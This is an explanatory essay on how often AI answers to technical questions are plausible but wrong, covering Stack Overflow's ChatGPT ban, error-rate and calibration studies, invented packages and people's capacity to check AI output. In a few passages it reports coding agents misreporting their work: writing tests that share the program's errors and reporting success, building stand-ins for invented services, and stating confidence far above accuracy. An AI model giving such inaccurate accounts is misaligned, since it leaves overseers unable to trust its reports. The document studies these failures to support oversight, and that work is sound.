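# Plausible but wrong AI answers to technical questions, and people's ability to check AI

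## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers have asked one another technical questions since 2008. In early December 2022, days after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, the site's moderators temporarily banned answers generated with it. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes their notice, in which they wrote that ChatGPT was right too rarely and that its answers substantially harmed the site and the people who came there for help. The primary problem, they wrote, was that ChatGPT's wrong answers "typically look like they might be good" and take very little effort to produce. Many of the people posting them could not or would not check them first.

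Thousands of such answers had already been posted, according to the notice quoted in ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*. Someone who knew the subject often had to read an answer closely to tell that it was bad, and the volume had "effectively swamped" the volunteers who did this reading. The moderators threatened sanctions against anyone they believed had used ChatGPT, even if the post would otherwise have been acceptable. A moderator can apply this rule without deciding whether an answer is right, because the rule depends on where the answer came from.

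The answers that troubled the moderators contained plausible errors, which are false statements or faulty code that a competent reader could mistake for correct on a normal reading.

### Why cheap answers overload reviewers

Anyone can answer a question on Stack Overflow. Readers vote each answer up or down, and answers with higher scores appear nearer the top. Readers also point out faults in comments and edit text that is unclear or out of date. An upvote earns the writer ten points of reputation, and users with more reputation can do more, such as edit other people's posts without review. The result is a public knowledge base, which is an open, searchable record of questions and answers that readers can vote on, comment on and edit. Someone who finds a page years later sees the answers together with the objections to them.

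All this depends on enough voters being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, and the site has always had few experts. In August 2012, about 6,000 of its 1.3 million registered users, less than half of one percent, had a reputation above 5,000. The points system also favors whoever answers first, which gives users a reason to paste in a chatbot's answer.

Suppose a user needs thirty seconds to copy a question into a chatbot and post the result, and a knowledgeable reader needs ten minutes to find and explain the fault. One hour of posting then produces 120 answers, which take twenty hours to review. If *n* answers arrive each day, each takes *t* hours to check, and volunteers have *R* hours a day for checking, the number of unchecked answers grows whenever *n* × *t* exceeds *R*. The effort of writing used to keep *n* low, because a detailed answer about database locking, for example,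 took a long time to compose, and most people who did not know the answer did not try. Chatbots removed that limit, but checking an answer still takes roughly as long as it did.

*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) calls this condition generation–verification asymmetry, in which the effort needed to produce one more contribution falls faster than the effort needed to assess it. The contributions need not be wrong. The recent history of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, shows why that matters.

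The curl project used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the burden of handling these reports in *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025). Each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team for perhaps half an hour each, and sometimes up to three hours each. This added up to about one and a half to twelve hours of skilled work per report, and the team had received eight reports in the previous week. Only about 5% of the year's submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. The project ended the rewards in January 2026 (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, 2026).

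Stenberg later wrote in *Ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. Accurate reports replaced them, each hundreds of lines long, and arrived at about twice the previous year's rate. For a time, Stenberg spent almost every working day going through them. Correct reports also take up reviewers' time, because someone has to check them to know that they are correct.

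Other open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and offer to change, show signs of the same pressure. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined 294 of them, with more than two million issues and pull requests (proposed changes that a maintainer must accept or reject). They used earlier activity to forecast 2025 and compared the forecast with what happened. More pull requests arrived, and maintainers accepted a smaller share. Among people who contributed only once, the acceptance rate fell 18% below the forecast. The method cannot separate the effects of AI from those of other changes in 2025, and a falling acceptance rate may reflect overworked reviewers as much as worse code.

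### How a language model produces an answer

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a system trained to continue text. Given a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The software picks one of the likely options, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Many systems can also search the web or run code while answering, but the basic procedure has no step that checks a sentence against the facts.

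The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers train such a model. In pre-training, they run an enormous amount of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts the text better. Researchers call the result a base model.

Pre-training produces plausible errors even when the training text contains no errors at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved this by comparing the writing of statements with the judging of them. Take a mixture that is half true statements and half random false ones, and use the model to sort it, counting a statement as true when the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible false statements. Let *m* be the share of the mixture that this method sorts wrongly,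 and *V* the number of plausible true statements. Then *g*, the share of the model's own output that is false, obeys

*g* ≥ 2*m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *δ* measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, a mismatch that is normally small after pre-training. Birthdays make a clear case. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so *V*/*E* is tiny, and no pattern connects a name with a date, so *m* is large for anyone the training text hardly mentions. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text occur there exactly once, the base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but only by having a very large *δ*, which is to say by failing to model language. The name of an option in a seldom-used programming library is rather like a birthday in this respect. Few pages mention it,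 and several other names would look just as natural.

After pre-training, developers use post-training to turn the base model into something that answers questions helpfully. Part of this is training on human approval, which means adjusting the model to produce answers people rate highly. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers usually train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Raters can mark down only the faults they notice. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it acknowledged that the model sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", ITPro reported. The company said that this stage of training had no source of truth to draw on, and that training the model to be more cautious made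 it decline questions it could have answered correctly.

For mathematics and code, developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward depends on a check, such as whether a program passes its tests. This helps wherever such a check exists, but programmers also ask many questions that can't be checked this way, such as which of two designs will be easier to maintain or why a colleague wrote a function in an odd way.

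The tests developers use to compare finished models may add to the problem. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point more on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring helps explain why confident guessing persists through post-training.

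### Accuracy, confidence and persuasiveness

People often run together three properties of an answer when they call it good.

Accuracy is the share of answers, or of single claims within answers, that are correct. An answer with nine true claims out of ten is 90% accurate when measured by claims, but the answer as a whole may be useless. Expressed confidence is how sure an answer sounds, based on its wording ("this will work", "this might work") or a stated percentage. Persuasiveness is how likely a reader is to accept an answer, whether or not it is correct. This varies between readers.

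Suppose a programmer asks how to remove duplicates from a list in the language Python while keeping the remaining items in order. An invented answer might run:

> Use `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`. Since Python 3.7, dictionaries keep their insertion order, so the duplicates go and the order stays.

This answer is right. If it used `set` instead of `dict.fromkeys`, and said "sets" instead of "dictionaries", it would be just as short and give the same kind of reason, but it would be false, because Python does not guarantee the order of items in a set. The new answer would be less accurate but just as confident, and just as persuasive, at least to a reader who does not know this about sets. A quick test may not reveal the error either. In the standard version of Python, the list 1, 2, 2, 3 comes out as 1, 2, 3, which is the correct order. The list 3, 1, 3, 2 also comes out as 1, 2, 3, when it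 should be 3, 1, 2.

Adding "I'm only about 60% sure, but" to the start of the correct answer makes it sound less confident, while the code stays correct. Some readers will hesitate at those words, but showing the output of a trial run could win them back, so that the answer persuades as many people as before. Persuasiveness can also change by itself. Shortening the correct answer to "Use `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`." leaves it just as accurate and confident, but gives a newcomer who has never seen `fromkeys` less reason to believe it.

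Readers respond to style. In a user study with the ChatGPT of the time, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) found that people preferred human answers overall but sometimes chose incorrect ChatGPT answers because of their articulate language, seemingly correct logic, and positive assertions. Models have changed a great deal since then, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still warns of over-reliance, in which users trust wrong outputs because the wording is fluent and confident.

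A false acceptance occurs when a reader judges a wrong answer to be correct. Calibration and verification can help prevent this. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a source is well calibrated, 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Calibration is a property of many claims taken together, so nobody can tell from the one answer about sets whether its source is well calibrated. Verification means testing an answer against something other than how it reads, such as by running the code or opening the documentation. Python's documentation describes a set as an unordered collection, so a reader who looks there can reject the false answer in a minute. A reader who runs the code instead has to pick a list that exposes the fault.

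### Coding agents and human oversight capacity

Programmers now also hand whole tasks to coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and change code over many steps. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who hands an agent a failing test. The model writes out a next step, such as running the test or opening the file that seems to contain the fault. Software around the model, called the harness, carries out the step and adds the result to the conversation. The model then receives the entire conversation again and writes the next step, repeating the process until the tests pass. Five leading agents produced more than 456,000 pull requests in six months, according to a count cited in the paper.

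The harness matters when judging how reliable "the model" is. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of one harness with the same model on 50 bug-fixing tasks. The share of bugs fixed did not improve significantly, although later releases processed nearly twice as much text. Fifty tasks may be too few to reveal a modest gain. Still, users commonly blame the model when an agent gets worse after an update, and the study gives them reason to suspect the harness too.

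An agent can run code before it reports back, so it catches many faults that a 2022 chatbot would have passed on. But the same model often writes both the code and the tests. Baltes and colleagues warn that generated tests can pass while resting on the same mistaken assumptions as the program they test. An agent that used `list(set(items))` to remove duplicates might try it on 1, 2, 2, 3 and report success, without noticing that the code can change the order of the items. They also relay a developer's account of an AI tool that invented external services and then wrote stand-ins for them, so the parts worked together even though the services did not exist. These are shared errors, which are mistakes found in both the check and the thing being checked because both got them from the same source.

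People can also make the same errors as AI systems, which affects human oversight capacity. This is people's ability to find out whether an AI system's output or conduct is acceptable, and to act on what they find. In December 2022, Stack Overflow's moderators could still act by punishing users and banning a whole class of posts, but they were losing the ability to find out which posts were acceptable because expert readers had too little time. If a programmer had learned from a chatbot the false claim that sets keep their order, more time would not help them spot the error in an agent's code that relied on it.

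Programmers increasingly learn about languages, libraries and even AI by asking an AI system. Can people check AI if much of what they know about the subject came from AI?

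## How often AI answers to technical questions are wrong

### ChatGPT's answers in 2023

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, which researchers at Purdue University published in 2024, is the most detailed early count of errors in ChatGPT's programming answers. They put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The sample was split roughly evenly between popular, average and little-read questions, and between new and old ones. Some asked about a concept, some how to do something, and some for help finding a bug. The researchers pasted each question, as originally written, into a new chat and graded the first reply.

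They graded each reply sentence by sentence, comparing it with the accepted answer, the one the asker has marked as solving the problem. They also consulted official documentation, tutorials and blog posts. The work took about 216 person-hours. A reply counted as correct only if none of its sentences contained an error.

By this standard, 52% of the answers contained incorrect information. The researchers also judged 77% of the answers verbose for containing repetition or material the asker did not need.

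The most common fault was misunderstanding the question, which occurred in 54% of the incorrect answers. For example, one user asked why the file upload area on a web page wasn't working. The fix was to add an identifier to the upload field in the page's code, but ChatGPT gave advice about file paths and browser rules for contacting other sites. Factual errors, such as claiming that a function does something it doesn't, appeared in 36% of the incorrect answers, faulty code in 28% and wrong terminology in 12%. Some answers had several of these faults.

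Of the code errors, 48% were mistakes in logic and 39% were incorrect uses of a function or library. Only 2% were syntax errors, which a computer rejects as soon as someone tries to run the code. Most of the faulty code therefore looked like working code, and a reader had to understand or test it to find the error.

GPT-4, a stronger model that cost $20 a month, came out in March 2023. The researchers gave it 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered 6 correctly. If it had corrected the same share of all GPT-3.5's wrong answers and made no new mistakes, about 37% of its answers would still have contained an error, though this is only a rough estimate because the sample was so small.

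The study also included a small experiment with 12 readers, 11 of them students. Each had twenty minutes to compare unlabeled human and ChatGPT answers for up to eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered wrongly. They could run code and search the web, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They preferred the ChatGPT answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. When an answer contained misinformation, they overlooked it 39% of the time. Twelve people are too few to establish how often readers accept wrong answers, and researchers have since run other experiments on readers.

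### A coding agent's replies in 2026

These figures describe models that developers have long since replaced. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, studied what a coding agent told its user during a real project, which is closer to current use. The project was a tool that examines Apple's compiled programs to work out the format of the messages they send and store. Anthropic's Claude wrote all 21,000 lines of the tool over several weeks, in response to 678 instructions.

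Leith used an AI model to split the 678 replies into 9,967 parts, each making roughly one statement. The study kept the 6,818 parts in closing paragraphs, highlighted takeaways or summary tables, where a user would be most likely to look, and scored about 3,900 of them.

Two AI systems from competing companies, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately judged Claude's statements. If Claude had reported that 1,174 tests passed, the judges could rerun the tests on that version of the program. If it had named the cause of a fault, they looked at whether a repair based on that diagnosis later fixed the fault. A human researcher then checked 400 of the verdicts.

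| Kind of statement | Accurate, according to Claude | Accurate, according to Codex | Human agreement with AI verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single fact | 94.3% | 94.4% | 98.2% |
| How existing code works | 91.1% | 89.5% | 98.0% |
| The cause of a fault | 89.3% | 90.5% | 96.6% |
| A proposed fix | 79.4% | 79.8% | 93.3% |

The figure for fixes is low partly because it counts a proposal as inaccurate if the user never adopted it, and users also turn down sound proposals when the benefit seems too small to justify the work. Excluding the unadopted proposals (107 of 712 by Claude's count) raises the accuracy of fixes to 93.4%, or 92.2% by Codex's count. These higher figures may overstate accuracy, since a user can also turn down a proposal because it is bad.

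Some of the errors were very plausible. At one point the user could not find a file that Claude had mentioned. Claude said the file was in its own workspace, which the user's system could not see. It then ran the same command there and got the same "file not found" message. The file had never existed, because every attempt to create it had silently failed.

On another occasion, Claude recommended raising the limit on how far a scan could run and said that no other setting would recover the missing values. The user asked for a trial first, so Claude tried three settings on 752 lists of values. None of them recovered any missing values, because the fault was in a different part of the program.

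The study covers one project, one family of models and an unusual subject about which Apple has published very little. Rates for a routine web application could be better or worse. One of the judges came from the same model family as the agent it was judging, although its scores differ little from the competing judge's.

### From claims to answers

Leith's 94.3% can't be compared with the 52% from 2023 without conversion, because the first is the accuracy of individual claims and the second is a share of whole answers.

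Suppose an answer makes *k* claims, each with probability *p* of being correct, and the errors are independent, so that one wrong claim makes the next no more likely to be wrong. The chance that the answer contains at least one error is then

1 − *p*^*k*

If each claim has a 94.3% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in four claims is 1 − 0.943^4, or about 21%. It rises to 44% for ten claims and 69% for twenty, so an agent that is right about almost every detail will still make a mistake in most of its long reports.

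The same formula also gives the accuracy per claim if we know the share of answers without errors. In 2023, 48% of ChatGPT's answers were free of errors, and the average answer ran to about 200 words. If an answer of that length makes twelve independent claims, 52% of answers will contain an error even when 94.1% of claims are right. That accuracy is almost exactly Leith's figure for single facts, but the match is partly a coincidence, because models have improved a good deal since 2023 and Leith's agent was answering harder questions about an unfamiliar program.

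Errors in an answer are not independent, because a model that misreads a question may get every claim wrong. If each of four claims has a 5.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that the answer contains an error ranges from 5.7%, if the claims are always right or wrong together, to 22.8%, if no answer contains more than one error.

Leith also counted the replies that contained at least one inaccurate part. Excluding fixes, the share was 23.0% according to Claude and 21.6% according to Codex. Including fixes, it was 29.5% according to both. Replies had about 4.7 scored parts on average. If errors were independent, the combined accuracy of those parts would imply errors in around 27% of replies. The lower shares of 23.0% and 21.6% are consistent with errors clustering, although variation in reply length has a similar effect. Errors in the parts that Leith left out would raise the count.

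Neither measure accounts for how serious an error is. Claude once told its user that four functions ran "millions of times" when its own measurements showed fewer than 300,000 calls for each. This error adds as much to the totals as a wrong diagnosis that wastes a day of someone's time.

### Questions about whole repositories

Programmers often need to understand a particular program, which may have thousands of files. They call these files and their history a repository. Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether AI systems can answer questions about a repository.

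*RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 500 questions that developers had asked about 50 software projects on GitHub. The projects averaged about 1,200 files and 380,000 lines. All the models used the same harness, Claude Code, which let them search and read the files. An AI judge scored each answer against a checklist drawn from the accepted human answer, with up to nine points for technical content and one for clarity.

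OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, with 62.7% of the available points. Claude Opus 4.6 came close behind at 62.1% and earned full marks most often, on 27.5% of the questions. Its other answers were not necessarily false, because an answer also loses points for leaving out something on the checklist. GPT-5.2 earned the clarity point 84.7% of the time but only 60.3% of the points for content, so many of its answers were well organized but wrong or incomplete. The models also tended to propose rewriting code when the user only needed to change a setting.

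Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* is stricter because it counts an answer only if it meets every requirement on a list. It includes 124 questions about large programs. On a leaderboard from about May 2026, GPT-5.5 led with 45.4%. GPT-5.4 scored 40.8% in the Codex harness and 36.3% in a simpler one called mini-SWE-agent, but that gap is five or six answers and could be chance.

A later listing, Mercor's *SWE Atlas*, gives a top score of 52.7%. However, the test conditions have changed along with the models. In July 2026 Scale Labs raised the step limit for newer models in mini-SWE-agent from 250 to 500.

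In *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026), models scored consistently well when they had to find a particular file or function, but much worse when they had to explain why the code behaves as it does or why its designers chose one approach over another. The location of a file or function is also easy to verify, since the user can open the file and look. To check an explanation of a design, the user may have to read a dozen files or ask someone who was there when the team made the decision.

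### Invented packages and outdated calls

Most programs rely on packages, bundles of reusable code that programmers download by name from a public registry. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Researchers can measure this error on a large scale because they only need to check whether a registry lists each name.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated a well-known test that Spracklen and colleagues ran on 2024 models. It gave about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the software packages they mentioned did not exist, depending on the model. In the earlier test, the averages were 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The one open model in the new test did about as well as the commercial ones, but the lowest error rate among the five models,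 3.63%, was no better than the lowest in the earlier test, 3.59%.

Counting responses instead of mentions gives lower rates, between 2.2% and 3.4%, and changes how the models rank. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names among its package mentions but the lowest share of responses containing one. It declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and a response without code cannot contain an invented package.

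Versions of Churilov's paper from earlier in 2026 gave rates about a fifth higher, mainly because they counted some correct code as wrong. In Python, the name a program uses for a package can differ from the name in the registry. For example, a programmer installs PyYAML but writes `import yaml`. The latest version, from November, allows for this and checks names against the live registries.

An invented package name usually causes an error message and some lost time, but it becomes dangerous if someone registers the name and publishes harmful code under it. Within about six months, roughly 1% of the invented names in Churilov's data had been registered, at least one of them with malware. All five models had invented 104 of the same names, so a second model asked whether one of these packages exists could repeat the first model's mistake. Checking the registry shows whether a name is listed,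 but a listed package may still be the wrong one or a harmful one.

The choice of prompts can greatly change how often models invent package names. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. The rate was between 0 and 10% on routine tasks, and between 40% and 73% on prompts the researchers wrote to elicit invented names. Churilov found a smaller effect, with prompts written by a language model leading to more invented names than real questions from Stack Overflow.

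Outdated function calls are harder to notice, because the function exists or used to. Maintainers call a function deprecated when they advise against using it, often because they plan to remove it. Code that calls it may work until the next upgrade. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) reports that in earlier work by Wang and colleagues, models used deprecated calls at rates of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) describes another test, in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had to write code for a stated version of a library. It solved 39.9% of the 116 problems, with ten attempts at each.

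Newer models still have this problem. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested leading commercial and open models on successive versions of widely used Python libraries. Stating the version in the prompt did not measurably improve results for any model family. The models' training text mixes code and documentation from many versions, and a version number in the prompt does not seem to be enough to separate them.

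AI answers have problems other than invented and outdated names. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 87 types of problem that developers blame on AI-written code, including leftover placeholder values and tests that check for the wrong result. The catalog draws on 914 code changes that seemed to repair AI mistakes, 299 chats in which the AI appeared to apologize, and 20 interviews. It gives no error rate, and because it depends on problems that somebody noticed, it probably underrepresents the most plausible errors.

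### What the rates depend on

AI answers are wrong more often when the topic is new or rare. In the 2023 sample, ChatGPT made errors on 45% of the popular questions and 58% of the little-read ones. It made errors on 47% of the questions posted before its release and 58% of those posted later. In RepoProbe, the average score was 57.6% for programs in TypeScript, a common language, and 38.4% for programs in QML, a much rarer language used to design interfaces. Models tend to guess when their training data contains little text about a subject, because of how developers train and score them.

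Models can also repeat answers from their training data. *Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Leary and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from 2024 on 482 Stack Overflow questions linked to Java projects and scored the answers out of ten. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 6.59 on questions from before the end of its training data and 5.44 on later ones. GPT-4o's average fell from 6.97 to 5.97. Some replies repeated the accepted answer almost word for word. The later questions may also have been harder, but the results suggest that tests built from old public questions overstate how well a model will do on new or private code.

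Models answer questions about software better when they can read its code. *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on questions about ten well-known Python projects, once from memory, once with the code stripped of comments and documentation, and once with the code, comments and documentation. On a scale from 0 to 1, access to the code raised the average score by 0.23. Documentation added less than 0.01 on questions that the code alone could answer, and 0.071 on questions written to depend on it.

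Part of the 0.23 comes from the scoring. A third of the score was for naming specific files and functions, and models with access to the code earned nearly full marks for this whether or not the rest of the answer was right.

Giving a model more material does not always improve its answers. *When LLMs Lag Behind* reports that models sometimes follow what they learned in training even when given the correct documentation. Alebachew and colleagues found that retrieving files from a project made answers worse when the question was unrelated to that project.

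Running code also lets an AI catch some of its errors. Leith examined 105 occasions when Claude wrote code and then ran tests. On 15 of them (14.3%), the tests exposed a real error, which Claude corrected before saving the work to the project's history. Eight of these errors were in newly written tests, only four were in the program itself, and three arose because Claude had changed the program correctly but had not updated the tests to match. An explanation can be tested this way only if someone works out what it predicts and tries it, as Leith's user did with the scan limit.

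Scores also depend on the grader and the grading method. Yang and colleagues had the same AI judge score answers in two ways, five times each. GPT-5.2 averaged 91.3% when the judge gave overall ratings and 76.3% when the judge had to work through a checklist. Overall ratings also varied more between runs, with one answer receiving 50% in one run and 90% in another. Alebachew and colleagues found a similar gap between judges. On questions that really concerned the projects, Claude rated its own answers 5.88 out of ten on average, while GPT-4o rated the same answers 7.21.

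Human graders also disagree. In the 2023 study, two researchers labeled 20 answers separately, and their agreement was only 0.45 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.83 after they rewrote their definitions.

### How often human answers are wrong

People answering the same questions would also make mistakes, so the error rate of one in five needs a human rate for comparison. Most of these studies cannot provide one because they use human answers as the standard of correctness. In the 2023 experiment, the 12 readers rated human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness on average and ChatGPT's answers 3.21, but these ratings were impressions, and the readers often missed errors.

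An accepted answer on Stack Overflow may still be wrong. The asker usually accepts an answer because it solved the immediate problem, and is often the person least able to judge it. Alebachew and colleagues, who used accepted answers as their reference, acknowledge that some may be wrong and that many go out of date as software changes. A 2012 answer saying that Python dictionaries do not keep their items in order was correct when written but has been wrong since Python 3.7, and it may still have its green tick and hundreds of votes. People also take a long time to stop using deprecated functions, as *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) notes, so outdated calls are not unique to AI.

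The largest recent record of human answers comes from Ethereum Stack Exchange, a sister site of Stack Overflow for people who write programs for the Ethereum blockchain. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (Abdelaziz, 2026) examined all 54,637 questions posted there from 2016 to 2025. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the questions by topic with an accuracy of 88% to 94%, as judged by three other models and a manual review of disputed cases. Abdelaziz recorded whether each question got an answer and whether the asker accepted one, but did not grade the answers, human or AI.

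About 82% of the questions received an answer, and askers accepted an answer to 46% of those. Fewer than four in ten questions therefore ended with an accepted answer. Both rates fell over the decade, and in 2025 they were 69% and 35% respectively.

These figures are weak evidence of how many answers were right. Askers with the lowest reputation accepted an answer to 20% of their questions, compared with 67% for those with the highest. Experienced users may write clearer questions, and newcomers may never come back to mark an answer. Accepted answers can also be unsafe. Abdelaziz cites earlier work that found security flaws in code from the site's answers.

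Error rates don't account for missing or slow answers. Nearly one in five people who asked a question on the site got no answer, and in 2025 the median wait for a first answer was almost 13 hours. A chatbot replies to nearly everything within seconds. Someone who gets no reply loses time but isn't misled, so whether a fast answer with a one-in-five chance of an error is better than none depends on how easily the asker can check it.

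Leith compares the agent's work with that of human programmers. Between 10% and 14% of the changes saved to the project's history were reactions to a fault, while the median share of corrective changes in a sample of 7,557 GitHub projects was 20%. The comparison may make the agent look more reliable than it is, because the agent had already corrected many of its errors before saving anything. Nobody has comparable figures for the mistakes that human programmers fix before they save.

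A fair test would have people and models answer the same new questions, and have graders check every sentence without knowing who wrote it.

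## How sure AI answers sound and how sure they should sound

If roughly one answer in five contains an error, readers need a way to tell which answers to check. How confident an answer sounds could help, provided that wrong answers sound less confident than right ones.

### How to measure calibration

Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. For each bin, they compare the average confidence with the accuracy, measured by whole answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE):

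ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the number of answers altogether, and the sum runs over all the bins. Suppose a model answers 100 programming questions. It gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 95%, and 48 of them (80%) are right. It gives the other 40 with an average confidence of 70%, and 30 of them (75%) are right. Then

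ECE = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.75 − 0.70| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11

The model's confidence is off by 11 percentage points on average. The formula uses the absolute size of each error, so overconfidence in one bin adds to underconfidence in the other instead of cancelling it.

A model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't help readers decide which answers to check. This model got 78 answers right, so it would have had an ECE of zero if it had stated 78% every time. For this reason, many studies also report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

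### Probabilities, stated numbers and tone

The confidence used in these formulas can come from the probabilities the model computes as it writes, a number it states when asked, or the tone of its prose. These three measures often differ.

The internal probabilities work well for single-letter answers on multiple-choice tests but badly for code, where they mostly measure how typical the text is. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had three models write thousands of short Python programs and tested whether each one worked and resisted a known attack. Only 5% to 17% did both, depending on the model and settings. Probabilities were available for two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both assigned high probabilities to nearly everything they wrote, and ECE was about 0.80. Most users could not consult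 these probabilities anyway, because some companies block access to them, as *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) notes.

The probabilities that the three models stated were better calibrated, with an average ECE between 0.25 and 0.46. Part of the remaining error arose because the researchers asked how likely a program was to be secure, assuming it worked, but then counted every broken program as insecure. When they asked only whether the program worked, ECE ranged from 0.42 to 0.78. When the models had to repair security flaws in whole repositories, the ECE of their security estimates was about 0.7.

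Newer coding agents are overconfident too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three of them 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of changes to real software that typically affect several files. A second agent running on the same model then read each finished change and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Tasks solved | AUC |
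|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The reviewing agents could read files but not run tests, which made their job harder than ordinary reviewing. Still, the low AUCs mean that their estimates barely separated good changes from bad ones. Estimates made before any code existed had slightly higher AUCs for all three models. With 100 tasks, these differences could be chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. In one case, an agent that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, citing the risk of not knowing the exact name of a setting. An agent that saw the finished change estimated 82%, but the change failed.

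Telling the AI reviewer to look for bugs lowered its confidence in code changes. One reviewer gave a one-line fix that added a field to a search an 85% chance of working. When told to look for bugs, it gave the fix 25%, because a later step would drop the field from the results. The fix did fail. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount for good and bad changes, so it improved calibration but did not help identify the bad ones.

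A single confidence score for a whole code change also does not show where the fault is. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) tested 14 models on revising code and found that scores for smaller pieces of the output were better calibrated than one score for all of it.

Models released since then differ widely. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about invented financial documents, asking each question three times. When the models were given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence was at least 90% for all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right, which gives an ECE of 0.16. Claude Fable 5's confidence was at least 90% for 97 answers, averaging 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. It was overconfident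 on the 20 answers with confidence in the 80s, of which 65% were right, but its ECE across Sánchez's four confidence ranges was only about 0.05. The automatic grader sometimes rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, such as a date written another way, so the true gap between GPT-5.6-sol's confidence and accuracy may be smaller.

Fable's result may not carry over to other tasks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to judge an author's age, and for five of them, stated confidence did not indicate whether the answer was correct.

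Tone is the only one of the three that users normally see, and the hardest to measure. One method, used in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), is to have several models score a sentence from 0 to 100 on its wording, ignoring whether it is true. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compared ways of expressing doubt in situations where a model should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it had to give a number. So a model can hedge in words but express certainty when asked for a number. Models seldom hedge unprompted, though. According to earlier work by Ulmer and colleagues, cited in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), they tend to favor helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. Few of these studies of tone concern programming.

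### How readers judge an answer's confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared three models' internal probabilities with 301 people's estimates of the chance that the models' answers were right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now obsolete. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation. Some were multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, and others were trivia. The researchers chose questions so that the models' internal confidence ranged evenly from low to high, which made wrong answers common.

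In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations the models normally gave. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, but the participants' estimates did so less well, at 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities contained information about which answers were doubtful that participants did not get from the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy.

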